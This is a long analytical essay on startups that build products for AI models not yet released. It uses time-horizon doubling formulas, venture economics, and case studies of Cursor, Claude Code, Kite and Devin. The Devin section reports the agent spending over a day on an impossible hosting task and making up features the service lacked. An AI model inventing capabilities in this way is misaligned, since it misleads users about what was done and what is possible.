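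The Craft suite also shows how much software agents can help write before it is ready for people to use. Its contributors and their agents produced 12 applications and 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days. By the project's own ratings, the median application is 50% ready for real work. A prediction that agents would soon produce code at this speed would have been right, but a business that needed customers to stop using Photoshop that month would have failed.

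Adoption can also be faster than forecast. Forecasters in the survey that overestimated SWE-bench scores for 2025 underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. *AI 2027* came closer, predicting $18 billion in annualized revenue for the leading company, while OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Customers evidently paid for AI sooner than benchmark progress alone suggested, so adding a standard delay for adoption would have made these revenue forecasts worse.

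Companies can also delay progress on purpose. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. AI Futures Project now forecasts only what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. This makes its forecasts clearer, but a missed date could mean either that the forecast was wrong or that companies slowed down.

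A partial restriction may have less effect than it seems to. When OpenAI limited work on its Astra-class models in August for security reasons, the number of chips assigned to those models fell by 59.2% in a week. But about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models, so total computing for the training work OpenAI analysed hardly changed.

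## Why startups build for models that do not exist yet

Building a product takes months, so a startup that waits until models are good enough will launch months after they are. Suppose a model that can do the job will arrive in W months, a startup that begins building now needs B months to finish its product, and a rival that begins once the model is out needs R months. The startup can launch after W or B months, whichever is longer, while the rival launches after W + R months.

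If the startup finishes its product on the day the model arrives, it will be R months ahead of the rival. Finishing sooner doesn't lengthen the lead, because the product won't work until the model arrives, and the startup has to pay its team while it waits. Ideally it would start building B months before the model comes out, which requires a forecast of W.

The lead from building early can be short. The venture capital firm CRV warns in *AI Product-Market Fit* that another startup can ship a credible imitation within weeks, and the company that supplies the model can do so within a few quarters. A lead of a few weeks matters only if the startup uses it to win something harder to copy, such as permission to connect to a large customer's systems.

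### The wait compared with 18 months of cash

If T is the doubling time, the wait is

**W = T × log2(required horizon / present horizon)**

If agents can complete four-hour tasks half the time, and the product needs them to complete 40-hour tasks at the same rate, the horizon has to grow tenfold, which takes 3.3 doublings. But many customers won't accept a tool that fails half the time. If they want an 80% success rate, and the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, the startup has to wait for another 2.3 doublings.

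| Doubling time | Wait for 50% success | Wait for 80%, if that horizon is 5 times shorter | Wait for 80%, if it is 10 times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 12 months | 20 months | 24 months |
| 129 days | 14 months | 24 months | 28 months |
| 212 days | 23 months | 39 months | 46 months |

A startup with 18 months of cash lasts until agents reach 50% success at either of the two faster rates. At the slowest rate, it runs out of money five months before then. If its customers want 80% success, it runs out of money too early at all three rates.

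The last column may be the most realistic. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimates for that model as task lengths of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The first is almost 11 times the second. For Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio was about ten.

Agents kept up with the faster rates in 2026, but they improve in jumps, mostly when a lab releases a new model. By Cotra's figures, Claude Opus 4.6 arrived about two months earlier than even a doubling time of 3.6 months would predict. A founder should therefore treat the formula's answer as the middle of a wide range.

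The formula must also use the present horizon for the customers' own work. A gap as large as the one Naam estimates for OpenAI's research would add 18 months to the wait, even at the fastest rate.

### What model makers, investors and founders advise

Anthropic (2026) advertised a session at its developer conference by saying that every founder of an AI company makes two bets, one on the product and one on where models will be in six months. Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, gives the same figure in *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, a February 2026 episode of Y Combinator's podcast The Light Cone. "We build for the model six months from now," he says, and he advises founders to look for work that models do badly today. If they make a product for today's model, he says, someone building for the next one will overtake them.

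Others plan different distances ahead. Rahul Sengottuvelu, chief technology officer of the finance company Ramp, tries to build three to six months ahead, according to Anthropic's *Building for the model that doesn't exist yet*. In Indie Hackers' *Closing in on $50M with an AI coding agent*, Igor Ostrovsky, founder of the coding-agent company Augment Code, advises founders to "plan for the model you expect to exist a year from now". The table shows how much longer the tasks could be by then.

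| How far ahead | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 129 days | At 212 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 7.1 times | 3.3 times |

Cherny's rule therefore supports designing only for tasks two or three times as long as agents can do now. A product that needs tasks ten times as long is a bet on the next year or two of progress. How far ahead a startup should plan also depends on how long its product takes to build. Augment needed just over a year to ship a private test version, so planning a year ahead made sense for it.

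These people all have something to gain from the advice. Anthropic sells models, and founders who design for the next one are likely to buy it. Y Combinator invests in startups. Cherny's employer, Anthropic, also trains the model that Claude Code is being built for, and it can afford to keep a product going if that model is late. Most founders have neither advantage. Ramp doesn't depend on selling agents, and the ones it described were mostly for its own staff, so a wrong guess about future models would waste some engineering time but wouldn't close the company.

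Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave similar advice in an interview summarised by 20VC (2024) that April. Startups could assume that models would stay as they were or that they would keep improving quickly, and Altman thought 95% should assume the second. The Decoder's *Sam Altman explains why OpenAI might steamroll your AI startup* quotes him as saying that OpenAI would "steamroll" startups that assumed the first, "Not because we don't like you, but because we have a mission". Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, suggested asking whether a company would be pleased if models became 100 times better.

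Altman's example of a coming improvement was GPT-5, which OpenAI released 16 months later. Other strong models came out in between, but a startup that needed GPT-5 itself and had a year's cash would have closed before it arrived. Altman was right that models would improve, but he gave founders no date to plan around. OpenAI also benefits if its warning persuades startups to stay away from features it wants to build.

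The venture capital firm Sequoia went further in *2026: This is AGI*, an essay by Pat Grady and Sonya Huang. "If there's one exponential curve to bet on", they write, it is the performance of agents on long tasks. They estimate that agents can work reliably for about 30 minutes and assume that this time doubles about every seven months. On that basis, they expect agents to do a day's work reliably by 2028, a year's work by 2034 and a century's by 2037.

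By those dates, agents would not reliably do a full day's work until 2028. A startup that needed them to, and had 18 months of cash when it read the essay in January 2026, would run out of money in mid-2027. Sequoia can wait until 2028, and Grady and Huang state plainly that they are investors.

In *We're in an exponential*, Perneti (2026), vice-president of engineering at Augment, explains why the company treats AI differently from earlier technologies. The iPhone and the internet spread exponentially but changed little as more people used them, whereas AI tools keep improving. Perneti concludes that in an exponential "positioning matters more than precision". That may be true for a company with paying customers and plenty of funding, but a startup with 18 months of cash would survive a 12-month wait and not a 23-month one, so it needs as precise a forecast as it can get.

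### Why venture funds accept the odds

Venture funds can back bets that fail for most founders, because a few large successes cover the losses on the rest. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examined US startups that first received early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss to their investors, while the 6% that returned more than five times the money invested produced about half of the total returns. Sequoia's $12.5 million investment in Google in 1999, for instance, was worth more than $4 billion by 2005.

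Investors can't simply pick those few. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one successful venture firm gave startups when the firm first invested. The correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was only 0.1. A fund therefore has to back many companies and prefer those that would be enormous if they succeeded. Altman, who also invests in startups, told 20VC that he would rather lose nine times out of ten and win big than do fairly well seven times out of ten.

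Suppose a fund puts equal amounts into 20 startups, each with a 10% chance of returning 30 times the investment and a 90% chance of returning nothing. On average the fund triples its money. If the startups succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 20 fail is only 12%. But each founder has just one company, with a 90% chance of failure. Founders may also suffer harms that no fund shares, such as the stigma of having failed.

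Startups that build for future models don't succeed or fail independently, because they all need agents to improve quickly. If each startup's 10% chance of success were just the chance that agents improve fast enough, all 20 would succeed or fail together, and the fund would have a 90% chance of losing everything. Real startups also depend on many other things, but a fund with 20 of these companies is still less diversified than a fund with 20 unrelated companies.

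Funds also limit their losses by investing in stages. In an example from Kerr and colleagues, a project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so on average it loses $10. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. The project would then make $890 on average, net of its cost. A 10% chance of that is worth $89, so it makes sense to pay up to $89 for the test. The overall chance of success is still 1%, but the investor avoids spending the $110 after a bad result. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) found that as experiments became cheaper, funds gave small sums to more startups and abandoned more of them.

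A founder can also work in stages. In the slowest case, 40-hour tasks are 23 months away. If the product takes six months to build, the startup could spend a third of its full budget for the first 17 months and the full amount for the last six, which would use less than 12 months of its full budget. Under the same plan, waiting 39 months for 80% success would use 17 months of it. The 18 months of funding that looked far too short would therefore be just enough, provided a small team can keep going for that long.

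The founder still has to know when to expand the team. An easy test is to try every new model on a fixed set of jobs from the product's intended market. Cherny keeps a set like this for each new model. Sengottuvelu says engineers need to know which problems the current model can't solve, because those are the ones to try on the next. A founder can learn more about one product from these results than from a general doubling time.

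### Abilities on another company's schedule

A January 2026 essay on "model-market fit" argues against building early. The term adapts "product-market fit", the point at which customers clearly want a product, to mean the point at which a model can do the job that the product promises. According to the essay, a startup that builds before a model can do that job is betting on improvements that another company plans, and the founder does not control whether or when they will arrive.

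The formula only helps estimate when a model will arrive, and it assumes a constant doubling time. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. If the doubling time were 3.6 months for half a year and then returned to 212 days, going from four-hour tasks to 40-hour ones would take about 17 and a half months instead of 12, so a startup with 18 months of cash would get the model it needs about two weeks before running out of money.

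Products that need judgment face a greater risk that the ability they depend on never arrives. Labs find judgment harder to train, partly because, as Newsroom America notes, success can take a long time to confirm. Nobody has measured a doubling time for such work, so the formula can't be used to estimate the wait. A startup whose agent fixes failing tests can roughly estimate its wait, but one whose agent decides which product a company should develop next is mostly guessing.

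ayushjj, in *Build for the model six months from now*, draws the opposite lesson from the same concept. Since model-market fit moves with each release, founders who anticipate where it is going should build more durable products. The example is Claude Code, which wrote only about 10% of Cherny's code when Anthropic released it. But people pick such examples after they have succeeded, so they can't show how often the bet fails.

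Waiting is also risky, because customers' expectations change. The investor Tunguz argues in *Product market fit not static* that models now change so quickly that a company has to keep re-establishing its fit with the market. A product that sold well last year may look poor beside this year's general assistant. Still, the model-market fit objection seems decisive against a startup that can't sell anything until the new ability arrives, though much weaker against one that can sell a simpler product now. Ostrovsky recommends shipping for the current generation of models while preparing for the next, and Sengottuvelu concedes that Ramp's product also has to work today. If sales of the simpler product covered half of a startup's costs, 18 months of cash would last three years.

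### Scaffolds that the next model makes useless

Founders who sell to customers today have to work around the weaknesses of today's models, usually with a better scaffold. Cherny estimates that this improves performance by perhaps 10 to 20%, and that the next model then wipes out the gain. Ramp's engineers say they have repeatedly removed parts of their scaffold because models no longer needed them. Cherny says no part of Claude Code's code is more than six months old.

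The doubling time gives a rough idea of how soon better models would match such a gain. Suppose a scaffold lengthens the tasks an agent can do by 10 to 20%. Models alone would improve that much in two to four weeks if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or in four to eight weeks if it is 212 days. If the scaffold takes longer than that to build and does nothing for the next model, the startup might as well have waited. Claude Code's plan mode, which makes the agent propose a plan before it edits anything, took far less time than that, so it made sense to build even though Cherny expects models to make it unnecessary. It adds a single sentence to the prompt asking the model not to write code yet, and Cherny made it in about half an hour.

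Astronomers worked out a more general version of this trade-off in 1999. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked when someone with a very long calculation should wait for a faster computer. If the job would take N months on today's machine and speed doubles every T months, then someone who waits s months before buying a computer finishes after

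**s + N × 2^(−s/T) months**

Waiting for faster computers lets a job finish sooner only if the job would take longer than T/ln 2 on today's computers, where T is the time it takes computer speed to double. If T is 18 months, the threshold is about 26 months, and any shorter job finishes soonest if it starts at once.

If agents do the building and their speed doubles every 3.6 months, the threshold falls to 5.2 months. A startup with a 12-month job would finish soonest by waiting about four months before starting, and the job would take nine and a half months including the wait. On this assumption, rapid progress weakens the case for starting early, because latecomers have better tools. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for people who don't program, took about ten days to build, and Claude Code wrote all of it, according to The Light Cone.

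A longer time horizon isn't the same as faster work, though. The trials with developers found nothing like a doubling of speed every few months, and Cowork reused the agent inside Claude Code. A team also learns nothing from customers while it waits. The calculation is most useful for long technical projects that a future model could do almost alone. It makes sense for a founder to postpone these if customers don't need them yet.

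Sequoia's Grady and Huang treat scaffolds as natural work for startups and credit scaffolds for the success of several popular agents, including Claude Code. Their view conflicts with Cherny's much less than it appears to, because scaffolds have two kinds of parts. Some, such as instructions that keep a model on task, make up for what the model can't do. Others, such as access to a company's error logs or a way to run its tests, give it something no model has by itself. Ramp removed much of the first kind but kept adding tools and information. It also kept strict limits on what its agents could reach, which remain necessary even with a smarter model.

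One developer started building a voice agent before models could handle phone calls well. In a discussion of the model-market fit essay, the developer wrote that some of the early work was thrown away and some became the foundation of the product. It was hard to know in advance which work would be kept. Even Cherny has guessed wrong. He once expected Claude Code's text-only interface to last about three months.

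### Products that gain and products that lose

When models improve, customers stop paying a startup to fix flaws that the new model no longer has, but the startup's other offerings become more valuable if a better model can do more with them.

| What the startup provides | After a much better model arrives |
|---|---|
| Instructions and checks that keep a weak model on track | Customers stop needing them |
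| A general feature, such as answering questions about a document | The model's supplier can offer it directly |
| Connections to a customer's records and systems | The agent can do more with them |
| Reliable tests of work in one profession | Agents produce more work to test |
| A complete service for a specialised job | It improves with the model, unless the supplier enters the same market |
| An agent for work that depends on judgment | It may have to wait for an unknown time |

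The second row is the danger Altman described. *Sam Altman on The Trajectory of Model Capability Improvements* (2024), a summary of a later interview, reports that OpenAI fully intends to fix each model's shortcomings in the next one. Altman advised startups to leave those shortcomings alone and build specialised applications, such as tutors and legal tools. A supplier can also take a startup's customers without improving the model. The writing tool Jasper, for example, lost revenue after its users found they could get much the same thing from ChatGPT.

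Olson (2024), in *Sam Altman warned OpenAI will ‘steamroll’ AI startups*, brings up Jasper but argues that most startups can avoid its fate. Olson runs Consensus, a search tool for scientific papers built on AI models, and so has an interest in the answer. Many companies start as a "thin wrapper", a simple product around someone else's technology, and Olson sees no harm in that if they add enough of their own over time. When OpenAI adds an ability, the startup gains it too. Large companies rarely give a narrow market their full attention, which leaves room for a startup that serves only that market.

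This is a good argument for specialised products, but it depends on suppliers not making them too. Connections to customers' systems may protect a startup less than they seem to. Ramp built Inspect, an agent that its staff can call from their workplace chat, and gave it access to the company's code, support tickets and error reports. In the conversation that Anthropic published, Cherny says that Anthropic's own Claude Tag sounds very similar and has replaced many special-purpose bots there. Ramp made Inspect for its own use, so it lost nothing, but a startup selling the same thing would have had to compete with its supplier for customers.

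A better model can also hurt a startup that charges a flat price per message. At the time of Ostrovsky's interview, Augment charged for each successful user message, whether it was a quick question or a job for an agent. As horizons grow, users can hand over much longer jobs in a single message. A message that once started ten minutes of computation might start ten hours, and a company with this pricing would have to pay for the extra computation until it changed its prices.

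## Companies whose bets paid off

Cursor and Claude Code are probably the two biggest successes among products built for models that did not exist yet. SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion in shares in August 2026, and Claude Code reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue within six months of its launch. Both had advantages that most startups lack. Cursor's founders tried GPT-4 months before the public could, and Claude Code's developer, Anthropic, trains the models that the product runs on.

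### Cursor's founders start with mechanical engineers

Four former MIT students, Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Aman Sanger and Arvid Lunnemark, started Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, in 2022. They expected AI to keep improving because research from 2020 had found that language models get predictably better with more data and computing power, even without new ideas. Truell described their plan to Newton in August 2025, in *Why tech is racing to adopt AI coding*. They would choose one kind of office work, build the best tool for it, and learn from its users how to improve the underlying AI.

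They knew programming best, but they thought other companies already served programmers well enough. They chose computer-aided design (CAD), the software in which mechanical engineers draw parts. For about six months they tried to train a model to predict an engineer's next step, much as Copilot predicts a programmer's next line.

Sanger explained to the podcast Latent Space in 2023 why this failed. The founders had used Codex as their guide, which they understood had been trained on about 100 billion tokens (fragments) of code. They could find at most 10 billion tokens of CAD data, so any model above a certain size memorised the examples instead of learning from them. Starting with a model already trained on text or code didn't help, because those models were bad at picturing objects in three dimensions.

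The founders were right that AI would improve quickly, but it didn't improve at what their product needed. None of them was a mechanical engineer, so they also had little intuition for the work. Truell later called the choice "a bad idea", according to *Cursor CEO on Scaling Through 'Mayhem'*.

Cursor's founders had tried earlier OpenAI models on code and given up, but GPT-4 brought them back to programming. In December 2022 they got early access to it through Converge, an OpenAI programme for startups, and tested it on the 164 problems OpenAI had written to test Codex. Aman Sanger, one of the founders, recalled that it solved 85% of them, compared with about 47% for an earlier OpenAI model and 30% for the best open model. It could also edit and debug code from their own projects.

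They launched Cursor in early 2023 to little notice. Truell's post about it on the forum Hacker News got 11 comments, according to Wang, Bornstein and Casado (2026), in *Cursor + SpaceXAI*, and only a small group of enthusiasts used it for much of that year. (Their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had invested in Cursor, so they have an interest in how the story sounds.)

### An editor for later models

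Most of Cursor's rivals sold add-ons for VS Code, Microsoft's popular code editor. Cursor's founders built their own editor from VS Code's public source code. In 2023 Sanger admitted that this had so far made little difference to users, because an add-on could do most of what Cursor did.

The founders did it because they expected models to write most code eventually, and thought programmers would then need something quite different from autocomplete. Microsoft decides what an extension can do in VS Code, and it also owns GitHub, which sells Copilot. Even GitHub needed a change to VS Code before Copilot could show several lines of grey text at once. A startup that needed a similar change might never get it.

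Because Cursor owned the editor, it could build Tab, which predicts a programmer's next change anywhere in the file, including changes to existing lines. Tab runs on Cursor's own models, and by August 2025 it was making more than a billion model calls a day.

Cursor was slower to bet on agents. Sanger said in 2023 that the company had tried them, but they produced a lot of code that was hard to check, and users would often have been better off writing it themselves. That fits METR's later measurements, which put GPT-4's time horizon at about four minutes. Sanger's team built tools for smaller steps and left whole tasks for later models. In October 2025 the company released Cursor 2.0, redesigned around several agents working at once.

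Revenue grew quickly throughout this period. Lenny's Newsletter reports $300 million in annual recurring revenue two years after launch. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts annualized revenue at $1.2 billion at the end of 2025, and Gradient's *Coding Agents 2.0* (2026) puts it at about $4 billion by July 2026.

### Agents raise Cursor's costs

Better agents also made some customers much more expensive to serve. Cursor's subscriptions had included a set number of requests a month, which carried the same risk as Augment's price per message. In mid-2025 Cursor switched to limiting computation instead. Some customers went over the new limit without realising it and were angry, and Truell admitted that the company should have explained the change far better.

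Truell told Newton that the typical cost of a request had changed less than the spread of costs. The price of Cursor's main individual plan was $20 a month. Suppose, hypothetically, that 95 of 100 subscribers each cost the company $10 a month and the other five cost $300 each. The average cost would be $24.50, so the company would lose money even though 95% of subscribers paid twice what they cost. A founder who designs for longer tasks therefore has to forecast the heaviest users' costs as well as the models' abilities.

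### Its own models, and the sale to SpaceX

The founders had expected to wait a long time before training their own models, but started much sooner. They still relied heavily on Anthropic and OpenAI for the models behind their agents (Associated Press, 2026), and both suppliers sold rival coding agents.

That became a serious problem in late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 and other new models could do so much unaided that many programmers stopped reading every line of code, which made an editor less important. Wang and colleagues describe a meeting on 5 January 2026 at which Truell told the whole company that it had to build a coding model as good as the best in the world. Cursor had released its first large coding model, Composer, the previous October. It released two more versions by the end of March, the second of which added Cursor's own training to Kimi 2.5, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot.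 In April it replaced its app with one that hardly resembled a traditional editor.

Cursor's first bet, owning the editor, worked for about two years. Then the progress its founders had counted on made the editor less valuable, and they had to make a second, more expensive bet on training models. Wang and colleagues write that Cursor didn't have enough computing power to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

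SpaceX had plenty of computing power after absorbing Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. In April 2026 it obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. If the purchase fell through, SpaceX would pay Cursor $1.5 billion in cash and provide $8.5 billion worth of computing. SpaceX announced in June that it would go ahead, and the deal took effect on 14 August, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). Cursor confirmed the sale and said it would now have the computing power to build stronger models that cost less to run.

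The value of the $60 billion deal depends on the value of SpaceX's shares. Cursor's owners received about 389 million of them, according to MENA Startup Digest's *SpaceX Completes $60B Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor*. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* gives a share price of $136.20 at closing, which makes the payment worth about $53 billion. Morningstar's *SpaceX* estimates that a share is worth $62, which would make it about $24 billion. Even the lowest figure is an exceptional result for a company that began in 2022. But Cursor achieved it by joining a company with its own data centres, so the sale is weak evidence that a startup can stay independent while its suppliers compete with it.

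### Claude Code begins as an experiment

Claude Code started with much less of a plan. Boris Cherny joined a small experimental team at Anthropic in September 2024. He says in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* that Anthropic thought any product it made should involve coding, because this would help it build better coding models and study safety, but that nobody knew what form the product should take.

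Cherny wanted to learn how outside developers connect their programs to Claude, so he spent a couple of days writing a small program of his own. It ran in a terminal, a window for typed commands, so he didn't have to design an interface. When he asked it what music he was listening to, Claude found out by writing a short program, in a programming language he didn't know, to open his music player. He wouldn't have thought of solving the problem that way.

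Cherny says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do little more than "fancy autocomplete" at the time. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that Claude worked for only seconds or minutes at a stretch and struggled to write terminal commands correctly.

Yet in late 2024 the same model was already fixing about half the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Everyday work is harder than a benchmark, which explains part of the difference. But a fifth of Anthropic's engineers used Claude Code on the first day they had it, so the model must have been useful for something. Cherny may now remember the model as worse than it was, which would make the bet look bolder than it was.

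He also says he felt there was a "product overhang" when explaining why he built Claude Code, meaning that the model could already do things that no existing product let it do. In *How Claude Code Is Reshaping Software—and Anthropic*, he says Anthropic built the product for where models were heading. Both reasons can be true, but only the second is a bet on future models.

### From a tenth of the code to all of it

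Anthropic released Claude Code to the public in February 2025. Cherny told The Light Cone that he still wrote most of his code by hand then, because the agent "wasn't very good at it". He estimated on that podcast that it wrote about 10% of his code, while *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, a set of notes on a different interview, gives about 20%, rising to 30% in May.

Use of Claude Code first rose sharply in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Claude Opus 4.5 followed in November, and Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, stopped writing code by hand. In one 30-day period that winter, he added about 40,000 lines of code and removed 38,000, and Claude Code wrote all the changes. He told Platformer that coding is solved only for the kind he does, on fairly new and simple programs, and that the model still makes mistakes for customers with huge, complicated ones.

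Outside Anthropic, Claude Code accounted for 4% of public commits on GitHub by February 2026, and its number of daily users had doubled in a month, according to *Head of Claude Code* in Lenny's Newsletter. The figure of $1 billion in run-rate revenue comes from Gradient, an investor in AI startups. The figure doesn't measure profit, and Gradient adds that Anthropic limited weekly use because heavy users on a $200 monthly plan could use far more than $200 worth of computation.

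METR's figures give a rough idea of how much progress Claude Code needed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest Claude model when Claude Code came out, had a time horizon of one hour, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 5 hours 20 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. If the horizon had doubled every 212 days instead, the same growth would have taken almost 17 months, and models like Opus 4.5 would have arrived around July 2026.

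Cherny's advice to build for the model six months ahead was slightly optimistic even in his own case, since the model that wrote all his code took nine months to arrive. A startup that launched the same product in February 2025 with enough cash for a year, and needed a model as good as Opus 4.5 to win customers, would have survived if models improved at the faster rate and closed if they improved at the slower one.

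### How much the winners can prove

People tell these two stories because the companies succeeded, and successes alone can't show how much foresight mattered. Suppose 100 of 1,000 startups forecast AI progress well. If 10% of them and 2% of the rest succeed, the winners will be 10 good forecasters and 18 others. Forecasting well makes success five times as likely in this invented example, yet most of the winners were lucky. Someone who interviewed only the winners would hear 28 plausible explanations and couldn't tell which ones to believe.

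Anysphere is a rare case in which the same founders made two bets on the same forecast within about a year. Their bet on CAD failed and their bet on programming succeeded, so believing that models would improve was not enough by itself. Programming had far more training data, its results are easier to check automatically, and the founders used their own programming product every day.

The founders' accounts have also changed over time. Sanger described the CAD project at length in 2023. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Cursor Team*, from October 2024, Truell answered a question about Cursor's origins by talking about tools for programmers and financial professionals, but didn't mention CAD. Wang and colleagues also mention an email program. These accounts are compatible because the founders tried several ideas, but someone who heard only the 2024 version would think their path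 to Cursor had been much more direct.

Forecasts recorded before the outcome are better evidence, and Cursor's founders made several:

| Who and when | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sanger, 2023 | Once models write 90% of code, autocomplete will be the wrong design | Right, since Cursor and its rivals moved to agents |
| Sanger, October 2024 | Within a year, Cursor will have to make its current version look obsolete | Cursor 2.0 came out a year later |
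| Truell, mid-2025 | In 6 to 12 months, programmers might hand over 20–25% of their job | Probably too low for many customers |
| Truell, August 2025 | At best, over half of programming in about a year | Plausible, but hard to score |

The last two are hard to grade because nobody measured exactly what Truell predicted. Cursor's chief operating officer told Wang and colleagues that the average business customer now gets about 65% of its production code from AI, but that figure may include autocomplete, and code is only part of a programmer's job. Truell also told Newton that the full transformation would take decades, but four months later new models threatened his company's main product. He and Sanger seem to have foreseen the direction of change very well, but not its speed.

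How much a company committed before it could know the result also helps show whether it was acting on a forecast. Cursor's founders took on the work of maintaining a whole editor while it brought them almost no advantage, which is good evidence that they believed their forecast. Cherny built the first version of Claude Code in a couple of days, and his team was trying several odd ideas at once without knowing which would work. That was a sensible way to look for a product, but one success among several quick experiments is not much evidence of foresight.

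Early access to models makes both bets less impressive as forecasts. Cursor's founders had already used GPT-4 by December 2022, while most of their competitors had to wait until March 2023. Anthropic likewise knows more than any outsider about its next model and when it will be ready. Founders without such access face a harder forecast, so these successes probably overstate their chances.

Distribution and cheap capital could also explain some of the growth. Anthropic had hundreds of engineers who could try Claude Code before anyone else, and it could afford to sell computation to heavy users below its usual price. Wang and colleagues say that the labs were willing to subsidise their own products, which makes it hard to separate demand for a better agent from demand for a cheap one. Distribution explains Cursor's early growth less well, because Microsoft and GitHub had many more users and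 could also get OpenAI's models. Yet Sualeh Asif recalls that Copilot hardly changed while models improved.

One could test these explanations with the companies' own records. If better models caused the growth, existing customers should have started giving the products longer tasks within weeks of a new release, even though prices hadn't changed. Customers of rival products that used the same model should have done the same. Cherny's account of the jump in May 2025 suggests that better models caused it. The evidence is weaker for Cursor's rapid growth in 2024, which Wang and colleagues attribute to word of mouth and don't connect to any particular model.

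The most useful missing fact is how many startups made the same bet. A founder could roughly estimate the success rate from a list of every company that began building coding agents in 2023, with each one's funding, launch date and outcome. Interviews with Truell or Cherny can't provide that rate.

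## Companies that were too early, stalled or were overtaken

Kite, Cognition, Windsurf and Poolside all bet that coding models would improve, and each had trouble for a different reason, but only Kite closed. Cognition's agent, Devin, disappointed its early testers and then recovered. Google and Nvidia paid billions for the technology and staff of Windsurf and Poolside, so a startup's investors can evidently do well even when its product never leads the market.

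### Kite starts ten years too soon

Kite began in San Francisco in 2014 and made an autocomplete tool long before GitHub previewed Copilot. It grew to around 15 employees, according to DevClass' *Kite AI coding pulled down to earth*. The team stopped work in 2021. In November 2022 the founder, Adam Smith, explained in a farewell post on Kite's website that the company had been "10+ years too early" and had never found a way to make money.

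Smith thought an AI tool had to make programmers ten times as productive to succeed. Kite's tool fell far short, mainly because the models of the time didn't account for how the parts of a project related to each other. He estimated that a tool able to write code reliably might cost over $100 million to build.

Coding agents became ordinary products around 2024, ten years after 2014, so his estimate of "10+ years" was good. METR's time horizons also show how far away the technology was. Kite took until 2019 to make something that many programmers wanted, and GPT-2, the best model from that year that METR has measured, could do tasks that take a person about two seconds. Models reached one-hour tasks in February 2025, about six years later, which is longer than any startup can plan to wait for its product to work.

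But Smith concedes that Kite could have built a successful business without a tenfold gain. Its 500,000 monthly users wouldn't pay. Kite claimed to make programmers 18% faster at writing code, which would save about 15% of the time they spend on it. If writing code is a third of the job, that is 5% of their working time, or $5,000 a year on a salary of $100,000. The employer gets most of that benefit, though, and Smith found that managers would pay only for distinct new abilities. DevClass adds that the free version already had most of the paid version's features.

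Kite then found a more promising product, a search tool for code, but after seven years the team was too tired to build it. Keeping a small team until models improve saves money, but the team may become too exhausted to continue before the money runs out.

### Devin's first year

Cognition announced Devin in March 2024 as a fully autonomous software engineer. A user could give it a job in the workplace chat program Slack, and it would work on its own computer, with a browser and a code editor. Cognition reported that Devin fixed 13.86% of the bugs in SWE-bench, about three times as many as earlier systems.

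Answer.AI, an AI research company, spent a month testing Devin on its own work. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) lists 20 tasks, of which 3 succeeded, 14 failed and 3 were inconclusive. In one success, Devin copied data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet, which took about an hour but only a few minutes of a person's attention. In another task, the team asked it to put several applications into one deployment on the hosting service Railway, which doesn't allow this. Devin spent more than a day trying and made up features that Railway didn't have.

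The team couldn't predict which tasks would succeed. All three successes came from the 11 tasks that involved new projects or research, and none from the nine that involved existing code. This is only weak evidence of uneven capability, because three successes scattered at random among the 20 tasks would all fall in the first group about one time in seven.

The 15% success rate is close to the 13.86% benchmark score that Cognition had advertised. *Testing Devin* (tuliren, 2024) describes a similar result from an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI, who spent $212 on ten tasks and got one full success and one partial success. The benchmark score was therefore a roughly accurate estimate of the chance that Devin would finish a real job, though the words "fully autonomous" would have misled anyone who relied on them. The match is partly luck, since good agents were fixing about half the bugs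 in SWE-bench Verified by late 2024, a far higher success rate than Devin's on these jobs.

Failures cost more with an agent than with autocomplete, because the user hasn't been watching. Nicholas Moy, formerly head of research at Windsurf, explains in High Signal's *The Post Coding-Era* that the user pays twice, once to work out what the agent tried to do and again to correct it. Suppose a job takes w minutes by hand. Describing it to the agent and checking the result takes c minutes, and after a failure the user spends s minutes trying to rescue the work before doing it by hand. Delegating saves time on average only if the success rate is above

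**(c + s) / (w + s)**

One Answer.AI developer spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature, then wrote it alone in about 90 minutes. Suppose giving a task like this to an agent takes 15 minutes of the developer's time, whether or not the agent succeeds. If the developer spends another hour on a failed attempt before giving up and doing the task by hand, the agent has to succeed half the time to be worth using. If the developer spends another three hours, it has to succeed 72% of the time. At a 15% success rate, even the developer who gives up after an hour takes almost an hour longer on average than someone working by hand.

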